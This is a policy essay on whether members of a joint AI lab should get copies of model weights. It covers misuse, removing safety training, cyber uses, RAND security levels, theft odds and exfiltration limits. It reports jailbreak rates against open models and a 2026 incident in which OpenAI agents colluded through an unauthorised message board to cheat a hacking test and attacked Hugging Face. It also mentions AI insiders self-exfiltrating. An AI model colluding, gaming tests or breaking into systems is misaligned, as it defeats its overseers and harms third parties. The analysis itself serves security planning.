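Copies could build trust by reducing what the host would gain from a seizure. If only the lab has the weights, the host can take the whole model by sending police to one building. If several members have copies, the host can still seize the chips and stop work on the next model, but it cannot deprive the others of this one. The host is therefore less likely to attempt a seizure, and a small member can join without having to predict who will win the host's next two elections. The reassurance is weaker for a member without the chips to run its copy.

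But members fear that a partner might deny them the model, and also that a partner might misuse it or let someone steal it. Giving each member a copy reduces the risk of denial but increases the risk of misuse and theft.

The second effect grows quickly with the number of members. Take a lab with nine founders, as in Forethought's plan. If the host alone keeps the weights, eight members must each trust one government to guard them. If all nine hold copies, each must trust the other eight:

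9 × 8 = 72

When every member holds a copy, there are 72 relationships to worry about instead of eight. A small member that distrusted the host still has reason to worry, because the host keeps the model and can misuse it. Secure access justifies these risks if the model drafts tax letters, but if it can break into banks, a cautious government might prefer that nobody had a copy, itself included.

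The host's reaction could also undo the benefit. A host that fears leaks may refuse to join, or may join and keep its best work at home. The United States already holds back in a similar way on network access, which it can end whenever it likes. Stan reports that a senior official told Politico that Washington wanted to be sure its own systems were secure before partners received new models. Washington would presumably be more reluctant to hand over a permanent copy, and it has shut out a close ally before, when it excluded Britain from atomic research in the 1940s. If American engineers brought only their second-best methods to the joint lab, the members would all have copies of a model that the host did not depend on.

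A lab made up of middle powers would have less of this trouble. Its host would probably have no better model of its own to withhold, and would need the partners' money and chips as much as they needed its data centre. Copies therefore seem more likely to win over members of such a lab than members of one led by the United States, which would be the most important member and have the most to lose from copies.

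Giving copies to only a few trusted members would limit the number of holders but bring back the ranking of allies that *Al Majalla* saw in the trusted-partner scheme. The members left out would have helped pay for the model and would know that the others didn't trust them with a copy.

### A vote on training, or a hold on the supply chain

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that even secure access to a model does not reduce the risks of the technology itself. Those risks depend on how developers train and test a model and how fast they move to the next one. A country that buys access has no say in any of this. They therefore argue for a joint lab, whose members would help make these decisions, though they admit that such a lab would not automatically put safety first.

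The same point weakens the case for a copy. By the time a member receives the file, the lab has already decided which behaviour to reward and whether to continue after a bad test result. The member can fine-tune the model afterwards, but it cannot slow down the original training. A government that cared mainly about safety would do better to bargain for a vote on training and release. It might oppose copies, since the lab's safety decisions no longer apply wherever a copy is held.

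Other analysts suggest that middle powers look for protection outside the lab. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) describes four possible futures, which differ in how fast AI advances and how far the best models are ahead of cheap or open ones. When progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has the motive and the means to restrict its best models. The article suggests that some countries should then hold a position in the AI supply chain that Washington cannot easily do without. It describes such leverage as valuable in almost every future, but does not say the same of shared models.

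Several allies already have such a position. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* names Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which play crucial roles in making chips and the machines that produce them. In the example above, leverage would protect a member just as a copy does. If the host would lose 3.5 as well by cutting off a full member, because the member would retaliate, the host gains nothing from the threat and the member keeps its full 3. Leverage also lasts longer than a copy because it can protect access to later models.

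This leverage works slowly, however. A government can cut off an API in an afternoon, while a halt in deliveries of chip-making machines might take months or years to affect existing data centres. It is also expensive to use, because the country that stops the deliveries loses the sales. In June 2026 all four of those countries lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else, despite their place in the supply chain.

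Leverage and copies therefore help over different periods. A copy would have kept a ministry working during those 19 days, while leverage might discourage a host from imposing a cut-off that lasted for years. The Netherlands could reasonably decide that it has enough leverage and need not insist on a copy. Most countries that might join a joint lab have nothing comparable to withhold, so a copy may be their only protection that does not depend on someone else's restraint.

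## What could a national programme do with its copy?

A copy that protects a member from the host also puts the model beyond the lab's supervision. The member could remove the safeguards, use the model for spying and cyberattacks, adapt it for the armed forces, distil it into a national model, or use it to help build a successor. These uses need very different amounts of chips, data and skilled staff. The danger a copy adds also depends on what the member could already do with the best open-weight model.

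### Removing the safeguards

A copy comes without the lab's filters and monitoring, so the only safeguards left are the refusals the lab trained into the model. Anyone who holds the weights can often reverse these easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute.

Removing a model's safety training costs very little. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that did it for less than $0.20, and an AISI finding that it can take minutes. The experiment used a company's fine-tuning API, so a joint lab that let members fine-tune its model over a network would have some of the same problem. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that running and fine-tuning the very largest models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which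 is a bigger obstacle for a lone criminal than for a government.

Recent tests suggest that the safeguards of open-weight models are weak even before anyone alters them. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models they tested. Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, published the work, so the comparison is not neutral. But AISI had also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of another Chinese model and Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 would help to develop cyberattacks but seemed to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards better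 than other Chinese models. Z.ai's own staff helped to write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which warns that users can strip the safety features from open weights.

The most promising defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can bring back knowledge that the model never had. Bengio and colleagues report that this can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities. This defence would probably help a joint lab more with biology than with cyberattacks, because members would want the model to find flaws in their own software, and a model that can do this can also find flaws in other people's. A state might also have its own specialist data to teach the model what the lab left out.

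Bengio and colleagues note that people can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. A member could likewise experiment on its copy until it found a way round the refusals, and the same method might then work on the version that the lab serves to everyone else. The lab could fix its own version, but only after learning of the method.

### Spying, cyberattacks and military use

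Of the possible uses, cyber operations require the least beyond the copy itself. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and built attacks on six recent versions of the browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each. The attacks let an attacker read files on a victim's computer once the victim loaded a web page. AISI's tests include a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. One long attempt cost about $85 with a leading closed model from early 2026 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

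Real networks are harder to break into than AISI's, which had nobody defending it. A state also needs people who can choose targets, keep an intrusion hidden and make sense of what they find. An established intelligence agency already has such people, so the copy makes its work faster and cheaper. The weights don't supply that expertise to a government without such an agency. Reading intercepted messages takes many more chips than breaking into networks, because the agency may have millions of messages, although a smaller model could do the first sorting.

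Adapting the model for military use requires specialised data. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that data for dangerous kinds of fine-tuning are often harder to get than the models, and that governments might therefore do better to guard the data. Guarding data works less well against a member state, because its armed forces own decades of maintenance records, sonar recordings and reports on exercises.

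The armed forces would find it harder to hire staff. CFG estimates that Europe has fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineering vacancy, and a defence ministry can hire only those who pass a security check. The ministry would also want its own chips on a classified network and months of testing before officers relied on the model's answers. A model that fills ten chips is too big for a drone or most vehicles, so the ministry would need a smaller one for those.

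### From a copy to a national model

Distillation is the usual way to get a smaller model. If the 2-terabyte example model were distilled into one with a twentieth as many weights, the smaller model would take up 100 gigabytes and fit on one chip instead of ten. The government could then run about ten times as many instances on the same machines. The smaller model would usually be worse at the hardest tasks, but that gap may not last long. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the frontier within a year.

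A scenario analysis, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), estimates that a frontier training run costs about $1.5 billion. Matching the previous frontier, by distilling a stronger model and training an open one further, costs tens of millions, roughly a fortieth as much. The analysis also projects, more speculatively, that the ratio between the two costs will grow into the thousands by 2030. A mid-sized state could afford tens of millions every year. The resulting model would share no weights with the joint model, so an inspector comparing fingerprints would find no match.

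Building a successor that is better than the joint model is much harder. The state would need the $1.5 billion, the training data and code, which the weights do not include, and a team that knows how to use them. It would also need a very large number of chips. According to figures from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, all countries other than the United States and China have together received only about 18% of the world's AI computing power since 2022. CFG notes that Mistral, Europe's leading developer, is 6 to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese models. A copy could write code for the successor, create practice problems and mark the successor's answers, but the state would still need to obtain the chips.

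The table gives rough judgements for a mid-sized European state that already has its copy.

| Use | Chips | Data | Staff | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing safeguards | A small cluster, briefly | Very little | One or two engineers | Very low |
| Cyber operations | A small cluster | Knowledge of the targets | Experienced operators | Low with a cyber agency, high without |
| Military adaptation | A secure cluster at home | The armed forces' own records | Engineers with clearance, testers | Moderate |
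| Distillation | Tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing | Mostly produced by the copy | A small expert team | Moderate |
| Successor | More than $1 billion's worth | A full training set and code | A frontier research team | Very high |

The most worrying uses in the short run are therefore among the cheapest.

### What a copy adds to open weights

A state without a copy can still download an open-weight model and do most of these things with it. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the extra risk that a release creates beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The same idea applies to a copy claim. If a member uses its copy to hack a ministry in another country, the attack counts towards the copy's marginal risk only to the extent that the best open model could not have done the same.

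Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding when a closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. Between January and May, Epoch AI had found an average gap of four months. In 2024 it had put the gap at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, a range that Özcan and colleagues still cited in 2025.

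The gap seems to be wider for cyberattacks. AISI measured it at 4 to 7 months in the summer of 2026, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on GLM-5.3 in October. However, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself, as could Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had come out only in April. An open model can catch up on the ability that matters most while still trailing on an average of many tests.

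All these figures start from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. A member that received the weights as soon as training ended would have a somewhat longer lead than the figures suggest.

It helps to turn months into abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of the tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. For closed models this length doubles about every 5.5 months, and Mozilla puts the open models 4.4 months behind:

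2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

The best closed model can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. For cyber tasks, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a February 2026 AISI estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time. The result of the same calculation depends heavily on whether the gap is 4 or 12 months. The last row assumes that the joint model equals the best closed model when training ends, and that the lab takes three months to deliver the copy.

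| | 4-month gap | 12-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| Task length, copy compared with best open model | 1.7 times | 4.5 times |
| The same for cyber tasks | 1.8 times | 5.9 times |
| Task the copy can do if the open model manages 8 hours | 13 hours | 36 hours |
| Lead left when the copy arrives | 1 month | 9 months |

A copy gives a cyber agency a modest advantage for a few weeks if the gap is 4 months. With a 12-month gap, the agency would have most of a year to use a model that could do in a single run what takes a person nearly a working week. A treaty drafted while the gap was 4 months could look careless if the gap later grew, for instance if the Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights.

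Nobody knows in advance when the next open model will come out. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, handles this with probabilities. Suppose that a state without the copy has the same chance of finding a good enough substitute in every month, and call the rate λ. The average wait is then 1/λ, and what the copy still adds after t months is, on average:

usefulness of the model × e^(−λt)

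If the average wait for a substitute is 4 months, the copy keeps 22% of its original advantage 6 months after delivery. If the wait is 12 months, it keeps 61%. Commey also counts theft, distillation and access through intermediaries as ways to get a substitute, so a state with a good intelligence service may wait less than the gap between open and closed models suggests. A copy gives a larger advantage to a state without such a service, if that state has the staff to use it.

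If a middle-power lab's model were as far behind the leaders as Mistral's are, anyone could already download one as good or better. A copy would then add almost no risk and have almost no value to a cyber agency. Members might still prefer it to a Chinese model they suspect of hidden loyalties. A government that would trust only American or European weights should compare its copy with Ergo, which was about six months behind, rather than with Kimi.

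In June, during the American cut-off, Uren (2026) drew a broader conclusion in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*: there is little point in restricting closed models if open ones can do the same things. This was premature, because CAISI found that GLM-5.2, probably the best open model for cyberattacks at the time, was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Two months later, GLM-5.3 brought the argument much closer to the truth, but only for the closed models of April, which had themselves been surpassed by newer closed models.

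Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can raise total risk substantially even if each adds an acceptable amount. A lab that sent its members every new model could defend each delivery by arguing that the model was only slightly ahead of the latest open one. But the members would always be a few months ahead of the public, which is much more useful to an attacker than being ahead once.

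### How quickly a copy ages

How quickly a copy becomes outdated depends on what a government uses it for. A model that translates court documents will do so as well in its third year as in its first, though a cheaper one may by then do the same. In cyber operations, the copy competes with defenders who get newer models. At AISI's estimated rate, the cyber tasks that frontier models can handle would be 5.9 times as long after one year and 34 times as long after two. Defenders also fix the flaws that attackers rely on. Fasano and colleagues report that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. An old copy would have trouble finding the remaining flaws, although the Firefox experiment shows that a fix can itself help attackers until users install it.

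On this view, a member that left the lab would be a problem for months rather than years. The argument fails if the copy can help build its own successor, because the member's lead over the best open models might not shrink. Bengio and colleagues list AI that speeds up AI research as one way progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030.

Let L be that lead in months when the copy arrives, and let g be the speed of the national programme compared with that of the open developers, so that g = 1 means the same speed. After t months:

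lead = L + (g − 1) × t

A small programme with a 4-month lead over open developers, working at a quarter of their speed (g = 0.25), would lose that lead after 5.3 months. If the copy doubled the programme's speed (g = 0.5), the lead would last 8 months. If the copy made the programme five times as fast (g = 1.25), the lead would grow, reaching 7 months after a year.

These numbers are invented. The last case is demanding because the open developers also use AI for their research, so the copy has to help the member five times as much as the developers' own models help them. Research also needs chips for experiments, however quickly a model generates ideas. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing power added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months, a pace that few members could match. A member with few chips would probably lack the computing power to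 test most of the model's ideas, so France or Japan might get further than Portugal.

Before sending anyone the weights, a joint lab should test how much the model speeds up AI research. A model that is harmless in other ways could still fail this test.

### More holders, less concentration?

One argument for giving member states copies is that otherwise one government has sole physical control of a model that several paid for. If the model is much better than anything else, the host government could use it to break into its partners' networks, and they would have nothing comparable to defend themselves with. Copies would end this monopoly. Tse and colleagues list the spread of power beyond a few countries and companies as one of the main benefits of open weights, because more people can then develop, test and govern AI.

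Giving copies to nine democracies is also very different from publishing the model. Commey distinguishes well-equipped attackers from opportunistic ones, who would misuse a model only if they could get it easily. Publication gives opportunists almost the full benefit of the model, since few could otherwise get anything like it, whereas copies in national data centres give them nothing unless someone steals or leaks the weights. Unlike anonymous downloaders, the nine governments are also easy to identify and have parliaments, courts and reputations to consider.

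Gomes adds that restriction has drawbacks too, because users who cannot get a model through supervised channels look for unsupervised ones and become more dependent on the few countries with large data centres. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the kind of chips that AI needs. If the lab refused a member a copy, that member might fine-tune a Chinese model in secret, and its partners would know less about its work than if they had given it the copy. But Gomes is writing about restriction without a supervised alternative. Good central access would provide one, so the argument supports central access as much as it supports copies.

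The benefits that Tse and colleagues describe also shrink when only governments hold the weights, because university researchers and small companies would not have access. Power would be spread more evenly between member states but might become more concentrated within each one, because the executive would have a powerful model without safeguards, and its opponents, journalists and the courts would not.

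The main difficulty is the number of independent decision-makers. Some harms need a monopoly, such as a host that uses the model to bully its partners, and copies make these less likely. Other harms need only one holder who decides to go ahead, such as a reckless cyberattack that spreads to hospitals in other countries. Every copy makes those more likely. Suppose that each holder has a 2% chance per year of doing something of this kind, and that their decisions are independent. With one holder the risk is 2%. With nine it is:

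1 − 0.98⁹ = 17%

The true figure could be lower, because partners watch one another and can retaliate, or higher, if one member's attack provoked another's. Elections may also put the model in the hands of 30 different governments across the nine member states over ten years, including some the founders would never have invited. This is less worrying for any single copy, because it becomes outdated, but the concern remains if the lab keeps sending new ones.

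Copies could also restart the race that a joint lab was partly meant to avoid. A member with the weights is closer to having a national programme, and it knows that the other eight are too. It may then keep its best engineers at home and put its next chips into a national data centre. If a model can speed up research on its successor, waiting becomes more dangerous, because a rival's small lead may grow. Members would then be dividing the resources they had pooled because none of them could build a frontier model alone.

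Refusing copies can cause a race as well. A member that expects the host to cut it off may withhold money from the joint lab and spend it on a national programme. Which effect is larger probably depends on how many chips each member has. Most middle powers could not get far alone, so giving them copies might reassure them with little risk of speeding up a race. If the lab included the United States, which has by far the most chips, the United States would already be ahead, and its partners' copies would give it a reason to move faster.

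## How much does each extra copy weaken security?

Even if nine governments all used their copies responsibly, a thief, such as a foreign intelligence service, could steal the weights from one of them and would then have the same powers over the model as that government. How much an extra copy adds to this risk depends mostly on how well its holder guards it and on where the joint lab would have kept the weights anyway.

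### RAND's five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) is the usual standard for measuring security. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | – | Ordinary commercial security products |
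| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | – | Weights only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | 2 | At most 20 people able to copy the weights |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading cyber powers | 4 | A hardware limit on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Those powers' top-priority operations | 8 | A fully isolated network, armed guards, nobody alone with the system |

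A layer counts as independent if it should hold even after all the others have failed.

The leading AI companies are probably around SL3. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that none had reached SL3, but in 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them broadly at that level. They can expect to stop a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee, but not the states that would most want a frontier model. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The top of the scale is also less precise than the table suggests. Some of RAND's experts thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

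*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an operation as the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It is a draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

### What SL4 and SL5 require of a member

Skilled people are probably the scarcest requirement. RAND's SL4 includes a security team of about 100, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience of hacking by capable states, both attacking and defending. Ten national operators would need about 1,000 specialists, including at least 100 with that experience. Most people with that experience probably gained it in the intelligence agencies of a few large states. France could perhaps staff a site from its own agencies, but a member with a small agency would have to take people from its own cyber defence.

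More sites also mean more insiders. If ten sites each let 20 people copy the weights, which is RAND's limit at SL3, 200 people would have that access. One of them may be enough to leak the weights. On the atomic bomb project, a single physicist, Klaus Fuchs, gave Soviet intelligence the secrets it needed.

Governments have an advantage over companies in vetting staff, because a state-run site could use the state's own security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff vetting, but they leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough for SL5 without a government's help.

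A member has to prepare its data centre before it receives the weights. The draft standard borrows from American rules for rooms where officials handle top-secret intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and entrances that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. It warns that organisations cannot add such features at short notice, so a member that received the weights before upgrading its data centre might keep them in an unsuitable building for years.

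SL5 also narrows the choice of suppliers. RAND would accept only hardware and software made by the organisation itself or recommended by a very reliable source, such as the national security community. The United States could draw up its own list of trusted suppliers, but most members would have to use an ally's. That would do little to reassure a government that wants a copy because it distrusts that ally. Belfield likewise expects that companies may need help from their state's intelligence agencies to reach SL4 and SL5. That help would be much better in some member states than in others.

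RAND adds that weights are significantly harder to protect in a country whose intelligence services have a history of domestic hacking or break-ins. A national operator licensed by such a country might have to protect the weights from its own government.

### From 2% to 18%

The risk of theft adds up across sites in the same way as the risk of reckless use. With ten independent sites and a 2% yearly risk of theft at each (an invented figure, like the other probabilities below), the chance of at least one theft is:

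1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%

The members would differ, though, for the reasons above. If nine of them get their risk down to 1% while the tenth is at 10%, the total hardly changes:

1 − (0.99⁹ × 0.90) = 17.8%

The weak site now adds more risk than the other nine combined, which together have an 8.6% chance of a theft. Halving the risk again at all nine would reduce the total to 14.0%, while halving it at only the weak site would reduce the total to 13.2%. The nine might therefore do better to pay for the tenth member's security than to improve their own. They may have to, because the tenth member bears the full cost of its own guards but only part of the damage from a theft.

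RAND lists stealing a less secure extra copy as one way to bypass an organisation's main defences. In one of its examples, a laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal data on 17.5 million people. In another, attackers got Uber's user data from backups that the company had protected less well than its main system. A. Q. Khan got access to European uranium-enrichment designs through a job with a subcontractor and took them to Pakistan.

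The 18.3% calculation assumes that thefts at different sites are independent. In practice, national sites would share the lab's software, the same make of chip and perhaps the engineers who install each new version. A flaw in the software or a disloyal engineer could expose all ten sites at once. If the risk at each site is held fixed, these shared weaknesses lower the chance of at least one theft in a given year, because thefts would tend to happen together.

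| Ten sites, each with a risk of about 2% | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|
| All of the risk is separate | 18.3% |
| Half is separate, half comes from a shared cause | 10.5% |
| All of it comes from a shared cause | 2% |

But the risk at each site would probably not stay at 2%. If ten sites run the same software, one flaw can open all of them, so an attacker has reason to spend much more on finding it. Even after a fix is released, the attacker needs only one site to be slow in installing it. Giving every site different software would avoid this, but would leave ten systems to keep secure.

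Attackers also choose their targets. An intelligence service that can manage only one serious operation a year gains little from a choice of ten equally strong sites, so the risk stays near 2%. If one of the ten is weak, the service will attack that one, and the risk is 10% however strong the others are. On this view, the number of copies matters less than how well the weakest site is guarded, unless attacks take so little effort that the service can try every site.

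### Getting two terabytes out of the building

A thief who has reached the weights still has to move them. The 2-terabyte example model comes to 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so the time depends on the speed of the connection:

At 10 gigabits per second: 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10¹⁰ = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

At 1 megabit per second: 1.6 × 10¹³ ÷ 10⁶ = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

The fast link can carry the whole model out during a lunch break. The slow one gives the security team six months to notice.

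RAND's SL4 would go further and cap everything that leaves a site over its network connections, for example at 5% of the weights' size per year. The site would enforce the cap with hardware, such as low-capacity cables, because an attacker who controls the software could switch off a software limit. For the example model, the cap is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second on average, so a thief would need 20 years to extract the weights. On a fully isolated SL5 network, no more than 50 gigabytes could leave in a month, and several people would have to approve each release. At that rate, the theft would take 40 months if the reviewers noticed nothing.

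RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful, others ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Each side may be right about different sites. A cap of 100 gigabytes a year allows about 17 billion words, at roughly six bytes a word. If ten million citizens each received 300 words a day from the model, they would reach the cap in less than six days, or in a few weeks if the operator compressed the text. A training site or a site that serves a few hundred analysts can work within the cap, but a national operator that serves the public cannot. Neither could the joint lab if it served the members' citizens from one site.

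*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes an arrangement that might make theft harder. Chips are kept in small groups, 128 in the paper's example, with fast connections within each group but only a slow one to the outside, which is enough for text answers. The aim is to keep the chips from joining a large training run, but the slow connection would also hinder a thief. However, a data centre would contain many such groups, each with its own limit on outgoing data and its own copy of the model. If each group could leak 5% of the model a year, a thief who controlled 20 groups could take a different 5% from each and have the whole model within a year.

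Ten national sites have the same weakness on a larger scale. A thief inside all of them would need two years to steal the model instead of 20, even if every site kept to its cap.

The members would also have to ensure that the caps stayed in place. The joint lab can inspect every cable at one site, but with ten sites the cables are in buildings that ten governments control, and one of those governments will eventually want to raise its cap to get faster service. Scher and Thiergart think it promising to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and monitor it closely. This becomes less practical with each copy that goes to another site.

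New versions cause a further problem because the lab has to send out the whole file deliberately. Under the draft SL5 standard, anything too large for the limit on outgoing network traffic travels on encrypted disks or similar media, which the limit does not protect. A lab with ten members and four new versions a year would make 40 deliveries a year.

RAND points out in a later report on protecting the research know-how behind AI models that know-how is spread across documents, conversations and people's heads, whereas an organisation can centralise and secure its weights. Giving copies to members loses much of this advantage.

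### Cheaper attackers

Tests in 2026 suggest that AI is making attacks much easier. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. The institute then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run without human help, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

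Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). However, the simulation had no security team watching it, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A real site at SL4 would have people looking for this kind of intrusion.

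The institute had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result is less relevant to the public versions. It is more relevant to copy claims because a government or thief with the weights can remove the safeguards too. A stolen joint model might then help the thief break into the remaining sites.

The best-defended targets have held up better. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model completed any in the top category, "Elite". This may not last, because even before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the level of cyber ability it calls "Critical". A model reaches that level if, for instance, it can build working attacks on many well-defended critical systems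 by itself, using flaws that nobody has yet reported.

Real attackers have mostly targeted organisations that neglect basic security. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen AI-driven attacks increase since September, and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. The hacking software the agency sees most often was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission, one of EFAI's founders. In security tests during the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, notes that most got in by simple means, such as reusing exposed login details.

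This matters most for the weakest holder. If a serious attempt costs about $50, an attacker can target all ten sites. A hundred attempts on each would cost $50,000, although a competent security team would probably notice long before the hundredth. The risk may change little at a strong site, while a careless one becomes much easier to steal from. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier models changes the risks for all organisations.

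Less capable attackers will soon have similar tools. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's warning that the shrinking gap between open and frontier models leaves defenders less time to prepare. If open models stay 4 to 7 months behind, they could match the December result between April and July 2027, about when EFAI should start work. A national site designed to withstand the attackers of 2026 would therefore be outdated before it opened.

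The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, suggests that an attack could start inside a secured site. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Between 7 and 13 July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a hacking test, although OpenAI was running them in separate, supposedly isolated environments. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. The investigators did not examine how good OpenAI's safeguards were or how far the intrusion went, so it is hard to say whether an SL4 site would have stopped the agents.

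A national site that runs hundreds of agents would have to treat them as possible insiders. Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that sabotage research or copy themselves out as an insider threat, but their first draft contains no defences designed specifically for it. The agents also spread their methods quickly. Within hours, hundreds were using one agent's way into Hugging Face. If ten national sites ran the same software, agents or human attackers could use a method that worked at one site against the other nine before most staff had heard about it.

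### Where would the weights be anyway?

Even if member states received no copies, a lab serving several countries would probably run the model in several data centres, so that answers arrive quickly and the service survives a fault. RAND's SL4 allows several protected sites, each with a copy of the weights.

The extra risk therefore depends on whether the national sites replace the lab's own data centres or add to them. Suppose again that each site has an independent 2% risk of theft a year. If the lab would have served everyone from three data centres, the chance of at least one theft is 5.9% a year, and adding ten national sites raises it to 23.1%. If the lab would have used ten data centres in the member states anyway, handing each one to its host government leaves the risk at 18.3%, provided the governments guard them as well as the lab would have.

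The lab can apply the same rules at all its own sites, move guards and engineers between them, and perhaps use secure enclaves to keep local staff from reading the weights. If it learns of a serious flaw, it can shut down its own sites within minutes, but it can only phone the members about their copies, and they may not answer. Since they have armed forces and intelligence agencies, some members might guard the weights better than the lab, but the overall risk depends heavily on those that do not.

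If the model is kept at a single site, the members could lose it to a fire or a bomb as well as to seizure by the host. RAND's list of threats includes both armed break-ins and military takeover. Extra copies help protect against such a loss, but the second copy provides nearly all of the benefit. The table assumes that each site has a 2% yearly risk of theft and a separate 2% risk of destruction or seizure.

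| Sites with a copy | At least one theft | Loss of every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.0008% |
| 10 | 18.3% | Practically zero |

The fear of losing the model therefore justifies two or three copies in different countries, not ten. The backups could be encrypted disks in vaults instead of working copies. A disk in a vault is much easier to guard than a data centre because it has no network connection and no users. It would protect the members against a seizure only if they could decrypt it without the host.

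## What happened when allies were refused a share of the atomic bomb project?

The closest precedent for a copy claim is Britain's attempt to keep its share of the atomic bomb project. The United States, Britain and Canada developed the bomb together during the Second World War, with the main plants and laboratories in the United States. Within a year of Hiroshima, the US Congress cut both partners off from most of the project's findings.

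Britain could probably have had better terms if it had joined sooner. In 1941 the British thought they were ahead in the science, and the historian Brown writes that they showed no enthusiasm when President Roosevelt proposed a joint project. A year later the American effort had outgrown theirs, and they had to negotiate to join it.

### Two agreements that almost nobody had read

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943. According to Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), the two governments promised never to use the bomb against each other, and to get each other's consent before using it against others or passing information to third parties. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would divide scarce materials and settle disputes. Canada did not sign, although Churchill sent its prime minister, Mackenzie King, a copy the same day, according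 to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1943).

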